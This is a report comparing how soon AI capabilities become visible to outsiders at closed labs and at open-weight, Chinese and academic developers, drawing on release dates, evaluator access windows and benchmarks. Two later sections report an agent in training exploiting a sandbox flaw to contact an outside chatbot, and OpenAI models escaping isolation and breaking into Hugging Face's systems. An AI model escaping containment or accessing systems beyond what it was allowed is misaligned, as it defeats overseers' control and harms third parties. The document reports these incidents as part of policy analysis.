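# How soon AI capabilities become visible: open-weight, Chinese and academic developers compared with closed labs

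## When does an AI capability become visible to outsiders?

An AI capability is something a model can do, such as repairing a large program or finding a previously unknown security flaw. The developer that trained the model normally learns of it first. Outsiders find out later from an announcement, a product, a downloadable file or someone's test results, and the delay depends on how the developer publishes. Some companies sell access to their models without releasing them. Others put the finished model online for anyone to copy, and universities and public consortia sometimes release the data and code too. Comparisons between these groups, such as how far open models trail closed ones or how far China trails the United States, nearly always use public dates because outsiders rarely have any others.

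### From training run to public release

A large language model is a neural network, which is made of layers of simple connected processing units. Each connection has a numerical strength, called its weight, and training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs improve. Once training stops, the weights are for most purposes the model, and anyone with the file that contains them and enough hardware can run it. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, while the developer of a closed model keeps the file.

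The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, divides training into two main stages. In pretraining, the developer trains the network on an enormous quantity of text, images or audio for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that isn't specialised for any particular task. Post-training then refines the model through further training on selected examples and reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results, so there is no natural end date. The report also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. The end of pretraining is therefore a weaker guide than it once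 was to what the final model can do.

Staff usually get a model before customers do. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) define internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and they expect the most advanced systems to exist inside companies first. Internal use can begin before training ends. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's statement that staff used its Mythos model widely "during the later stages of its development".

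*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a company may use a model only internally for its entire lifetime. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected labs to keep models capable of AI research internal, and only 20% expected public deployment. One participant described a lab that trains a large model, keeps it, and sells only cheaper models trained on its outputs (a technique called distillation). Customers would then see only the weaker models, and the original would never have a public release date.

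A model becomes public in several steps, which have no fixed order. The first announcement may be a blog post with the developer's own scores, or little more than a name. Hosted access begins when the developer lets outsiders use the model on its servers, through a chat app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and receive its answers. The developer of an open-weight model also posts the weights, often on a public repository such as Hugging Face. The developer may publish a technical report on how it built the model and how the model scored, or a system card on the model's abilities, risks and safety tests. At some point, an outsider tests the model and publishes the result.

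Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that a developer can change the model behind an API without notice or block a user at any time, whereas a downloaded copy of the weights stays the same. The copy can be expensive to run, though. They estimate that Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, needs at least eight Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. A tester without that money has to rent machines or use a hosting company that offers the model.

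*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) describes six levels of release, from most closed to most open: no access outside the developer, staged release, use on the developer's own servers, use through a cloud service or an API, download, and public release of the whole system. A model can move from one level to another. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a staged release in which a developer offers API access, looks for harmful abilities, may train the model further for safety, and only then releases the weights. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gives a shorter sequence: research, internal deployment, and external deployment.

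### Observability lag

The observability lag of a capability is the time from the moment a model has it to the moment outsiders can see it:

observability lag = visibility date − completion date

A model's completion can mean the end of pretraining or the end of all training, and its visibility can mean any of the public steps above. One model therefore has several lags between completion and visibility, and a lag figure means very little without the two dates it was measured between.

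Heron is a hypothetical open-weight model, and the dates here all fall in one 365-day year. Pretraining ends on 10 January. Staff start using an early version on 1 March, and post-training ends on 20 March. The developer announces Heron with its own test scores on 15 April and opens an API on 6 May. An outside group tests the model through the API and publishes its results on 20 May. The developer releases the weights on 17 June and the technical report on 1 July.

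| What outsiders get | Date | Lag from end of pretraining | Lag from end of all training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement with developer's scores | 15 April | 95 days | 26 days |
| Hosted access | 6 May | 116 days | 47 days |
| First independent test | 20 May | 130 days | 61 days |
| Weights | 17 June | 158 days | 89 days |
| Technical report | 1 July | 172 days | 103 days |

That makes ten lags, from 26 days to 172, all of them correct. But comparing developers by different lags can mislead. Suppose a closed developer followed Heron's schedule but never posted weights. An observer would date the closed developer by hosted access and get 47 days, but date Heron by its weights and get 89. Both developers worked at the same pace, so the 42-day difference comes entirely from the choice of evidence.

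In practice, discussions mix different starting points. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, Buck counts about seven months for OpenAI's GPT-4 from the end of pretraining, but ten for its o1 model from the date by which a forerunner called Q* existed. Both starting points are reasonable, but the resulting figures measure different things.

Heron also stayed the same after 20 March, but real models may keep changing. The French company Mistral previewed its Large 4 model in October 2026, gave it three more weeks of reinforcement learning, and released the weights on 29 October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* that the model's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding work in a computer terminal, rose from 28% to 41% over those weeks. Dating the 41% from the preview would make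 the capability public before it existed. It is safer to choose a level of capability and then find when some version of the model reached it. By that rule, the 41% was at most about three weeks old when the weights came out, unless Mistral had a stronger version that it did not mention.

"Outsiders" is also an imprecise term. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four independent organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, that evaluate models and safeguards from inside the company. Such an assessor could see a capability well before customers do. For the public, the lag lasts until the assessor or the developer publishes.

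### Existence, ability and ingredients

Outsiders can learn that a model exists, what it can do, and what went into it. They often learn these on different days.

Outsiders can learn that a model exists long before they learn what it can do, since a name or a rumour is enough for the first. OpenAI had earlier said that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability in the company's safety framework. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that further tests had shown that Astra met the threshold. Readers of the earlier statement knew about the model but not whether it had that level of ability.

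Developers can also disclose what a model can do without giving outsiders access to it. The research group Epoch AI lists o3, another OpenAI model, as published on 20 December 2024 and released on 16 April 2025, 117 days later. It lists AI co-mathematician, a Google DeepMind system, as published in May 2026 and labels it "Unreleased". Anthropic published evaluation results for Mythos a month after deploying it internally, and Buck notes that it had no plan to release the model at the time. Such results are evidence, but outsiders without access cannot rerun the tests, and the developer chooses which results to show.

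Many developers never fully disclose the compute (the amount of calculation spent on training), data and method behind their models. In Stanford HAI's *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), the institute's director James Landay objects that someone who downloads a model still cannot see how its developer built it or what data went in. He calls releasing a model this way "open distribution". Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the formal definition of open source AI requires. It also describes an exception, a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together.

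Outsiders have to rely on estimates of compute, which vary in quality. Epoch AI estimates compute for the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in an entry it marks "Likely" and for the closed GPT-5 in an entry it marks "Speculative". It gives no estimate for GPT-5.5. However, a model's ingredients can occasionally become visible before anything else about it. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company disclosed how it divides its computing power, competitors could learn of a new pretraining run well before the model's release.

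### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Outsiders mostly learn about an AI capability from benchmark scores. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, so different models can be compared on the same tasks. Once the leading models all score near 100%, a benchmark no longer separates them, so comparisons across several years need some way to link scores on old benchmarks to scores on new ones.

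The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one such method. Epoch AI combines scores from 41 benchmarks into a single scale, using the models that have taken more than one of them to work out which are harder. The statistics come from educational testing. Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, each model has a capability, and Epoch AI estimates them all together from the equation

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

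A model whose capability (ECI) equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. For example, ARC-AGI has a difficulty of 145.4 and a fairly steep slope of 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 140 should score about 25% and a model with an ECI of 150 about 72%. On WeirdML, which has the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, the same two models should score 39% and 59%. The ECI scale is fixed by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

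A model enters the index only if at least four of its normalised benchmark scores lie between 10% and 90%, so a model without published scores has no ECI, however capable it is. The calculation doesn't use release dates, which are added only when someone plots ECI scores against time.

### The developers

"Chinese" and "open" are separate properties, and most combinations of them exist. They are easy to conflate because Chinese companies release many of the strongest open-weight models.

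| Developer | Closed weights | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Western company | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Mistral Large 4 (Mistral) |
| Chinese company | Qwen 3.6 Plus (Alibaba) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
| Academic or public group | no prominent example | Apertus (Swiss consortium) |

Each cell in this table describes a release, so one company can appear in several cells. Alibaba offers Qwen 3.6 Plus through an API but has posted the weights of many other Qwen models. OpenAI keeps its flagship models closed but released gpt-oss-120b with open weights in August 2025. A release can also fit more than one row. Epoch AI, for example, credits the open-weight GLM-4.6 jointly to the Chinese company Z.ai and Tsinghua University.

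The differences matter because common indicators use release dates for all these developers. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January. Release dates are "observed without uncertainty", as its description of the method says, but nobody outside the companies observed when either side reached its score. Epoch AI cautions that the real gap may be larger, partly because leading closed labs do not always release their most capable models.

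For each open-weight model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days between the first day a publicly available closed model had an equal or higher score and the day the open model's weights became public. By this measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on 4 November 2026, was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models. If Anthropic and Moonshot waited equally long before release, 64 days is also the gap between when they reached these scores. If one of them waited longer, the figure partly reflects the difference in their release delays.

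## How long do closed Western labs hold a capability before outsiders see it?

Closed labs seldom disclose when they finished training a model. In the cases outsiders can date, the lag ranges from one to ten months, but the starting point differs in nearly every case, so an average would mean little.

| Model | Start date | What the start date means | Visibility date | What outsiders got | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
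| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About August 2022 | End of pretraining | 14 March 2023 | Access to the model | About 7 months |
| o1 (OpenAI) | November 2023 | First reports of Q*, a forerunner | 12 September 2024 | Access to a preview version | About 10 months |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | Late January to late April 2024 | "Training", not further specified | June 2024 | Access to the model | About 2 to 5 months |
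| o3 (OpenAI) | 20 December 2024 | Announcement; completion was earlier | 16 April 2025 | Access to the model | At least 117 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 2026 | Start of internal deployment | 2026 | Evaluation results, no general access | About 1 month |

### From training to release

Buck counts seven months between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release, which means pretraining ended in about August 2022. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* quotes a passage of the system card in which OpenAI says it began recruiting outside experts that same month to probe the model and give feedback. OpenAI therefore spent at least part of the seven months testing the model. Seven months is a fair estimate of how long GPT-4's underlying ability existed before customers could use it, but it overstates how long OpenAI held back a finished product.

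The ten-month figure for o1 is harder to interpret. Buck writes that OpenAI kept o1 secret for that long, but that count starts with Q*, a forerunner whose performance isn't public. If Q* was much weaker than o1, the ten months measure the age of a research idea rather than the age of o1's abilities. The independent evaluator METR received o1-preview on 3 September 2024, nine days before its release. OpenAI therefore probably had o1's abilities for between nine days and ten months before the release, and the public dates don't narrow that range.

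The lag for Claude 3.5 Sonnet has to be estimated from a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in late January 2025, he wrote that "Sonnet's training was conducted 9-12 months ago", which means between late January and late April 2024. He also wrote that Sonnet came out 15 months after the original GPT-4, which means June 2024. The lag is then about five months if training ended in January and about two if it ended in April.

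Two months is the natural figure if Amodei meant that training began twelve months earlier and finished nine months earlier. If he was only being vague about the end date, the gap could be anywhere from two to five months. It is also unclear which model he meant, because Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet under the same name in October 2024. Counting to that release would give six to nine months, although his "15 months" only fits the June version. He also did not specify whether "training" included post-training. Even so, the disclosure was unusually precise. The software developer Simon Willison wrote that he had not seen these details about Sonnet anywhere before.

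Willison also recalls a rumour that Sonnet was distilled from a larger, unreleased model called Claude 3.5 Opus. If so, Anthropic would have had a stronger model before it trained Sonnet, and Sonnet's dates would have understated the company's lead. Amodei denied that any larger or more expensive model was involved. But he also wrote that AI companies use some of their spare chips to train larger models that "are not yet ready". A lab could therefore release one model soon after developing it and keep the capabilities of another, never released, hidden for much longer.

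Mythos Preview has the shortest lag in the table, partly because the measurement starts late, at internal deployment after pretraining was over, and stops early, when evaluation results were published. The lag to general access had no end date.

### Announcement and access

The measured delay can depend heavily on whether it ends when a lab announces a model or when the public can use it. Epoch AI's publication and release dates for OpenAI's o3 are 117 days apart. During that time, outsiders knew that OpenAI had the model and had seen some of its scores, but the public couldn't run it. A chart of AI progress based on announcements would put o3 in 2024, almost four months earlier than a chart based on public access. The announced scores may also come from an earlier version than the one customers receive, as with the preview of Mistral Large 4.

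A gap this long is unusual. In Epoch AI's table, publication and release fall on the same day for GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, for Anthropic's Claude Opus models from 4 to 4.7, and for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro. So for most flagship models from mid-2025 to spring 2026, an observer can use either date. But matching dates don't show when the developer finished the model. It may have finished the model a week before announcing it, or kept it secret for six months.

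Some of the smaller differences in the table also don't measure how long a lab held back a finished model. Epoch AI lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as published on 17 April 2025 and released on 17 June, but the June date belongs to a later version of the model.

### What outside evaluators' access reveals

Developers sometimes let outside organisations test a model before release. The model must exist by the time they test it, so the time from testing to release gives a minimum for the lag. miclchen collected the disclosed testing dates from system cards, technical reports and METR's reports. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did most of the research, with human spot-checks, and miclchen advises anyone who needs verified figures to consult the original documents.

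The disclosed access periods run from three working days, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had with Claude Opus 4.6, to about four weeks, which METR had with GPT-5. The length of a test isn't the best measure of the lag, though, because developers often need more time between the end of testing and the release. The better floor is the time from an evaluator's first access to the release date:

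| Model | Evaluator | First access | Release | Minimum lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | METR | 3 September 2024 | 12 September 2024 | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | METR | 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI | 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | UK AISI | 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Apollo Research | 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
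| GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 2 April 2026 | 23 April 2026 | 21 days |

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, worked on GPT-5.5 for only eight days but started three weeks before the release. UK AISI had three working days with Opus 4.6, which would suggest a much shorter minimum holding time than the 12 days between Apollo's first access and the release.

These figures are lower bounds on how long some version of the model existed before launch, and training may have continued during that time. Evaluators often test a checkpoint, a copy saved partway through training, and the final version may be stronger. Starting in early March 2024, about two and a half months before launch, OpenAI gave outside testers snapshots of GPT-4o, some from earlier stages of training. Treating the first snapshot as the finished model would overstate the lag for GPT-4o's final abilities.

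In most cases, the lag is probably considerably longer than the floor. The developer has to train a version worth testing, and usually tests it internally before sending it to anyone else. Staff may already be using it for ordinary work. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025), at least one AI company reported that outside safety tests finished only after broad internal deployment. At such a company, evaluators' dates miss part of the time when hundreds or thousands of employees already had the capability.

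The figures are also less precise than they appear. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini gives 15 days for the same work that METR describes as taking three weeks. Many companies disclose no dates for their outside tests, so the models with known windows may not be typical.

Pressure for longer testing would lengthen the minimum delay before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations of the most serious risks. Of the models in the table, only GPT-5 had that much time between first access and release. Short testing windows can also leave outsiders with less information about a model. Apollo decided to give no formal assessment of Opus 4.6, which was released on 5 February 2026, because the experiments it considered necessary would have taken too long to develop.

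### Has competition shortened the lag?

Buck argues that AI companies now tend to release a model fairly soon after they finish training and evaluating it, because their rivals are close behind. OpenAI had a large lead when ChatGPT appeared, but Buck doubts that it could still hold back a leading model for seven months. Amodei's account of the market in November 2026 is consistent with this. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company waited seven months, a competitor would often release something as good in the meantime.

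The dated cases are too few to confirm this. GPT-4's seven months run from the end of pretraining to public access, while Mythos's one month runs from internal deployment to a set of test results, so the apparent steep fall between them compares different intervals. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two to five months may be a fair comparison with GPT-4 if Amodei was talking about pretraining, but that would compare only one model from each of two companies.

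OpenAI's release schedule provides better, though indirect, support for Buck. By Epoch AI's dates, OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 between 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026, or one every 65 days on average. If each had waited seven months after completion, OpenAI would have had about three newer flagship models finished but unreleased at any time. This is possible, but it seems an odd way to compete. However, the argument only applies to the delay between the end of all training and release. Several versions could share one pretraining run and differ mainly in post-training. Each might then come out within weeks of completion, even though the underlying network was already many months old.

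Buck also estimates how much an outsider would gain from knowing what insiders know. Given a hypothetical choice, Buck would be indifferent between having a job at a frontier AI company, with the access to private information that normally comes with it, and seeing now everything Buck would otherwise learn roughly 2.5 months from now. Buck says the median view among the company staff Buck asked was similar.

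Buck's figure of 2.5 months covers any information that would help to make AI go well, so it shouldn't be read as the lag in seeing capabilities. That information includes how companies train models to behave safely and how trustworthy their managers are, which Buck considers more important than early knowledge of capabilities. An employee also sees the unreleased models of only one company and has to wait for the others like everyone else, which lowers the value of the job even if that company's lag is long. On the other hand, Buck is a well-connected researcher who hears rumours and talks to people at the labs all the time. Somebody who only reads public announcements would presumably need a crystal ball that looked more than 2.5 months ahead.

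When progress speeds up, even a constant lag can hide a larger improvement. Two months of unreleased work might mean a modest improvement at the pace of 2023, but a much larger one could occur in that time if AI systems do much of the research. Buck also expects the lag to grow in that situation, because a company whose models accelerated its own research and put it clearly ahead would feel less pressure to release them.

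### Models held back in 2026

Companies began to hold back some of their strongest models in autumn 2026, although the reasons they gave had more to do with safety than with a comfortable lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes the essay's account of two recent decisions. Anthropic had "paused the general release of new frontier models" until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, and had restricted staff use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

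A pause on release lengthens the lag for any model that is already complete, and this pause would last until the classifiers were good enough. Restricting staff use can make the lag look shorter to anyone who measures it from internal deployment, because that deployment starts later, even though the restriction doesn't change the model's age.

Johnson reports that Anthropic delayed the public release of its latest model by six weeks, but the passage that StanislavKrym quotes is about pretraining. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January at the earliest. That postpones the capability itself and doesn't lengthen the time between finishing a model and outsiders seeing it. An observer who saw only a late release date could easily mistake a delay in training for a delay in release.

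OpenAI's pauses in 2026 also affected training. The most detailed account is in a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release, and that it was holding back its largest planned training run. It then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after an agent in training used a flaw in its isolated environment to send questions to an outside chatbot. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes how the company resumed frontier training with stronger containment. A two-week halt in reinforcement learning lengthens the lag by two weeks if the lag is measured from the end of pretraining, but not if it is measured from the end of all training.

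The reviews OpenAI described in November are likely to matter for longer than the pauses. A model has to pass one safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. In the planned staff stage, employees use the model in their real work, outside the isolated research environment, and OpenAI uses what it learns to help decide whether to release the model. Each step takes time, and OpenAI may decide against a release if the evidence for a model's safety falls short. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, the company went further and argued that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues.

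Buck may still be right about competition. Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay in such a close race, which suggests that waiting puts a company at a real disadvantage. But competition evidently isn't the only thing that affects release timing. A company with a rival a few months behind can wait some weeks and still be ahead, and if several leading companies adopt similar reviews, none of them loses much ground to the others by waiting. Lags will most likely vary more from model to model within the same company. Routine upgrades could still reach customers within weeks, while the company might hold back a model that crosses a danger threshold for months or never release it.

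### Results without the model

Outsiders heard about several of the most capable models of 2026 well before they could use them, if they could use them at all. On 18 August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI's Astra had come close to the company's critical threshold for cyber capabilities. Two weeks later, OpenAI confirmed that Astra had crossed it and set out the safeguards that a release would need. A model at that level, given suitable tools, can find new security holes in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them largely on its own.

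Some disclosures are unplanned. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their isolation during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, the company that hosts many open-weight models. According to 日本時事新聞, the main actor was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Without the breach, outsiders might never have learned what that model could do. OpenAI began treating the episode as a security incident on 5 July and published its report 52 days later, on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research published their own investigations, so the public didn't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

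Outsiders can conclude more from such a result if they can check it. This is easiest in mathematics, because people can verify a proof without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. Retraction Watch reported in October 2026 that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematics problems, and had withdrawn three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error. The manuscripts established that the model could do original mathematics before anyone outside the company could try it.

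The 372 results are much weaker evidence of how reliably the model could make publishable progress than of whether it could do so at all. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Math from OpenAI*, puts the number of problems the model received at about 4,000, mostly with a single prompt each, so it made publishable progress on about 9% of them. Without the number of attempts, readers couldn't tell whether the results came from a model that solved nearly everything or one that failed 99 times out of 100. Few announcements of a single striking result say how many attempts were made.

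Cost is usually harder to infer than reliability, because a company can spend far more on a research demonstration than any customer would pay for an answer. OpenAI's account of its research practices, as reported by 日本時事新聞, describes a system of 10,000 agents, each a copy of a model working through a task on its own. The company assembled it to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluid flow. A result from 10,000 agents working together shows more about what the company can do with that much computing power than about what one copy could do for an ordinary user on the day of release.

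The breadth of a capability is also hard to judge. A model that proves new theorems may not be good at running a business or repairing a large program. Evaluation results such as those for Mythos help because they cover many kinds of task, but they include only the kinds the developer chose.

Cryptography is the extreme case. In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said that "in recent months", while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose and when. On 2 December, US agencies announced that American companies had made discoveries affecting cryptography in current use. Anthropic and OpenAI identified the discoveries as theirs three days later.

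Outsiders know very little beyond the fact that the capability exists. The statement names no algorithm, and it credits the discoveries to researchers who were testing models, which leaves open how much of the work the models did alone. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the companies won't publish their methods or the exact timelines of discovery. The companies had an obvious reason for caution, since a published method could help attackers before anyone had replaced the weak systems. But the lag can't be calculated even roughly, because "recent months" could mean two or six, and the models may have been capable of the work for some time before anyone asked them to try.

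## Are open weights released as soon as a model is finished?

Developers often do not release open weights as soon as a model is finished. Some post the weights on the day the model first becomes available in any form, but several leading open-weight models of 2026 appeared first as a hosted preview or an announcement, and the weights followed weeks later. In both cases the developer had the model before it first appeared, and developers rarely disclose how long before.

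### Dates of hosted access and weights

| Model | Developer | First hosted access, preview or announcement | Weights | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 20 November 2024 (R1-Lite preview) | 20 January 2025 | 61 days |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI (China) | 11 July 2025 | 11 July 2025 | 0 days |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2025 | 0 days |
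| Grok 2 | xAI (US) | August 2024 | August 2025 | About 12 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek (China) | April 2026 (preview) | 13 August 2026 (official version) | 105 to 134 days |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 16 July 2026 (announcement) | By 17 August 2026 | At most 32 days |
| Qwen 3.8 | Alibaba (China) | 19 July 2026 (preview) | 13 August 2026 | 25 days |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral (France) | Early October 2026 (preview) | 29 October 2026 | About 3 weeks |
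| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | No firm date | 4 November 2026 | Unknown |

In five of the eight cases with usable dates, the weights came out within about a month of the model's first appearance. The cases are prominent releases rather than a random sample, so the proportion may not hold for open-weight models in general.

The table also covers only the last part of the observability lag. For an open-weight model that starts as a hosted product,

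lag to weights = (hosted access − completion) + (weights − hosted access)

and the completion dates are mostly unknown, so outsiders can only fill in the second bracket. If Alibaba finished Qwen 3.8 a week before the preview, the full lag was 32 days. If it finished 90 days before, the lag was 115.

The last column shows a zero for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b because outsiders got the hosted model and the weights on the same day, but OpenAI probably had a nearly finished version at least 25 days earlier. On 11 July 2025, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI had planned to release its open-weight model the following week but needed time for more safety tests.

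The 105 to 134 days for DeepSeek V4 Pro probably overstate the delay because the model, like Mistral Large 4, improved a great deal after its preview. *China’s AI Giants Embrace Open Weights, Putting Pressure on Closed-Source Rivals* (Lv, 2026) reports that the official version scored 62.7 on DeepSWE, a test of AI coding agents, compared with 12.8 for the preview. The coding ability that DeepSeek released in August may have been only days old. The 61-day figure for R1 has the same weakness, since R1-Lite was an earlier model and the final R1 went online on the day DeepSeek posted its weights.

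Kimi K3's weights are harder to date. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026), written on 17 August, includes K3 among the models whose open distribution Beijing had evidently accepted, so the weights came out no more than 32 days after the announcement. It also links to a preliminary assessment of K3's cyber capabilities that British and American government testers published in July, within 15 days of the announcement. An official outside test can therefore come very soon after a model appears.

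xAI, the company behind the Grok models, has waited far longer than the others. It released the weights of Grok 2 about a year after customers could first use the model, and by then it was already selling Grok 4. Lv expects something similar for Grok 4.6, which came out as a closed model on 13 August 2026 and could be opened after several more generations. Weights that arrive so late are useful to people who want to run or study the model, but they reveal little about what the company can currently do.

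### Why some developers hurry and others wait

A developer that posts its weights gives up its monopoly on selling access to the model. Any company with enough chips can then host the model, often at a lower price because it didn't pay for the training.

According to Webster, the attention DeepSeek received in January 2025 showed Chinese start-ups that an open release could help a company attract investors and staff. These start-ups also have limited access to advanced chips, which makes it hard to serve many users while training the next model. A company that couldn't meet demand anyway loses less when others host its model. Alibaba has a further reason to release its Qwen models openly, because people who build on them may later buy other services from its cloud business.

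Most of these benefits favour a quick release. A release attracts the most attention if the model is among the best available, and that status may last only weeks. In mid-July 2026, Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reported that the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that offers software developers hundreds of AI models, were all Chinese and open-weight. A company that delays posting its weights risks losing those developers to a rival whose model they can already download.

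The usual commercial reason to wait is revenue from hosted access. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) argues that openness and profit are compatible, since a developer can still sell cloud access, agent platforms and fine-tuning (further training for a customer's purpose). But hosting earns more while the developer is the only host. A few weeks of exclusive access before releasing the weights would be a natural compromise, and Qwen 3.8's 25 days are consistent with that. Alibaba may equally have spent those weeks finishing the model, and the dates don't show which explanation is right.

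### Alibaba, Z.ai and Meta change course

In spring 2026, some Chinese companies stopped releasing the weights of their newest models. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* reports that, within about a week, Alibaba launched Qwen3.6-Plus and Qwen3.5-Omni only as hosted products and Z.ai announced that GLM-5-Turbo would be closed. Hwang, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, notes that Alibaba had released the weights of the previous Omni model. Tencent and Baidu, two of China's largest internet companies, already kept their flagship models closed.

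ChinaTalk attributes this shift mainly to a shortage of money. Gulf investors, for example, had put about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI but only about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu (now called Z.ai). Goodwill from free downloads couldn't fund tens of billions of dollars in spending, so Chinese labs needed customers who would pay for access.

Hwang reports more specific reasons from the companies. Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, told investors that customers who had planned to run open models on their own servers were gradually moving to cloud APIs. He also said the company no longer needed open source to become known abroad. Alibaba's cloud business pointed out that developers downloaded its Omni models less than its other models. The Qwen researcher Chujie Zheng wrote that building a state-of-the-art flagship always comes first, and that releasing smaller, less competitive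 models was not especially urgent. If so, some weights may arrive late simply because the company has not made releasing them a priority.

The shift toward closed releases partly reversed within a few months. On 13 August, Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B, which Lv describes as the first downloadable model from the company's flagship Max tier. The earlier Qwen3-Max had been available as a hosted product since September 2025, but its weights were still unreleased after at least eleven months. Z.ai also returned to open releases. Webster lists its GLM-5.2 among the openly distributed models of that summer, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports the release of GLM-5.3's weights in October. By July, Axios also counted a Tencent model among the popular open-weight models.

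The reversal was only partial because Alibaba kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed. Competition may have played a part, since Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8 three days after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which attracted enormous attention. But Alibaba may have decided earlier. ChinaTalk had predicted in the spring that even a spectacular DeepSeek V4 would not change the business reality facing the other labs. A company's recent release habits are evidently a poor guide to what it will do a few months later.

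Outsiders can still test a closed Chinese flagship model through its API and see roughly how good it is. But the model won't appear on any chart that tracks China's progress by open weights, even though its developer hasn't slowed down.

Meta changed course in a similar way in the United States. It had released the weights of its Llama models for years but then kept its flagship, Muse Spark, closed. In August 2026, Lv reports, Meta released an open-weight model called Muse Glimmer and said it planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, a flagship. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued for openness in a letter titled "The Future is Open". Until then, Meta's open weights had shown little of its best work, and even after the announcement outsiders had to wait for the flagship's weights.

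### Registration of AI services in China

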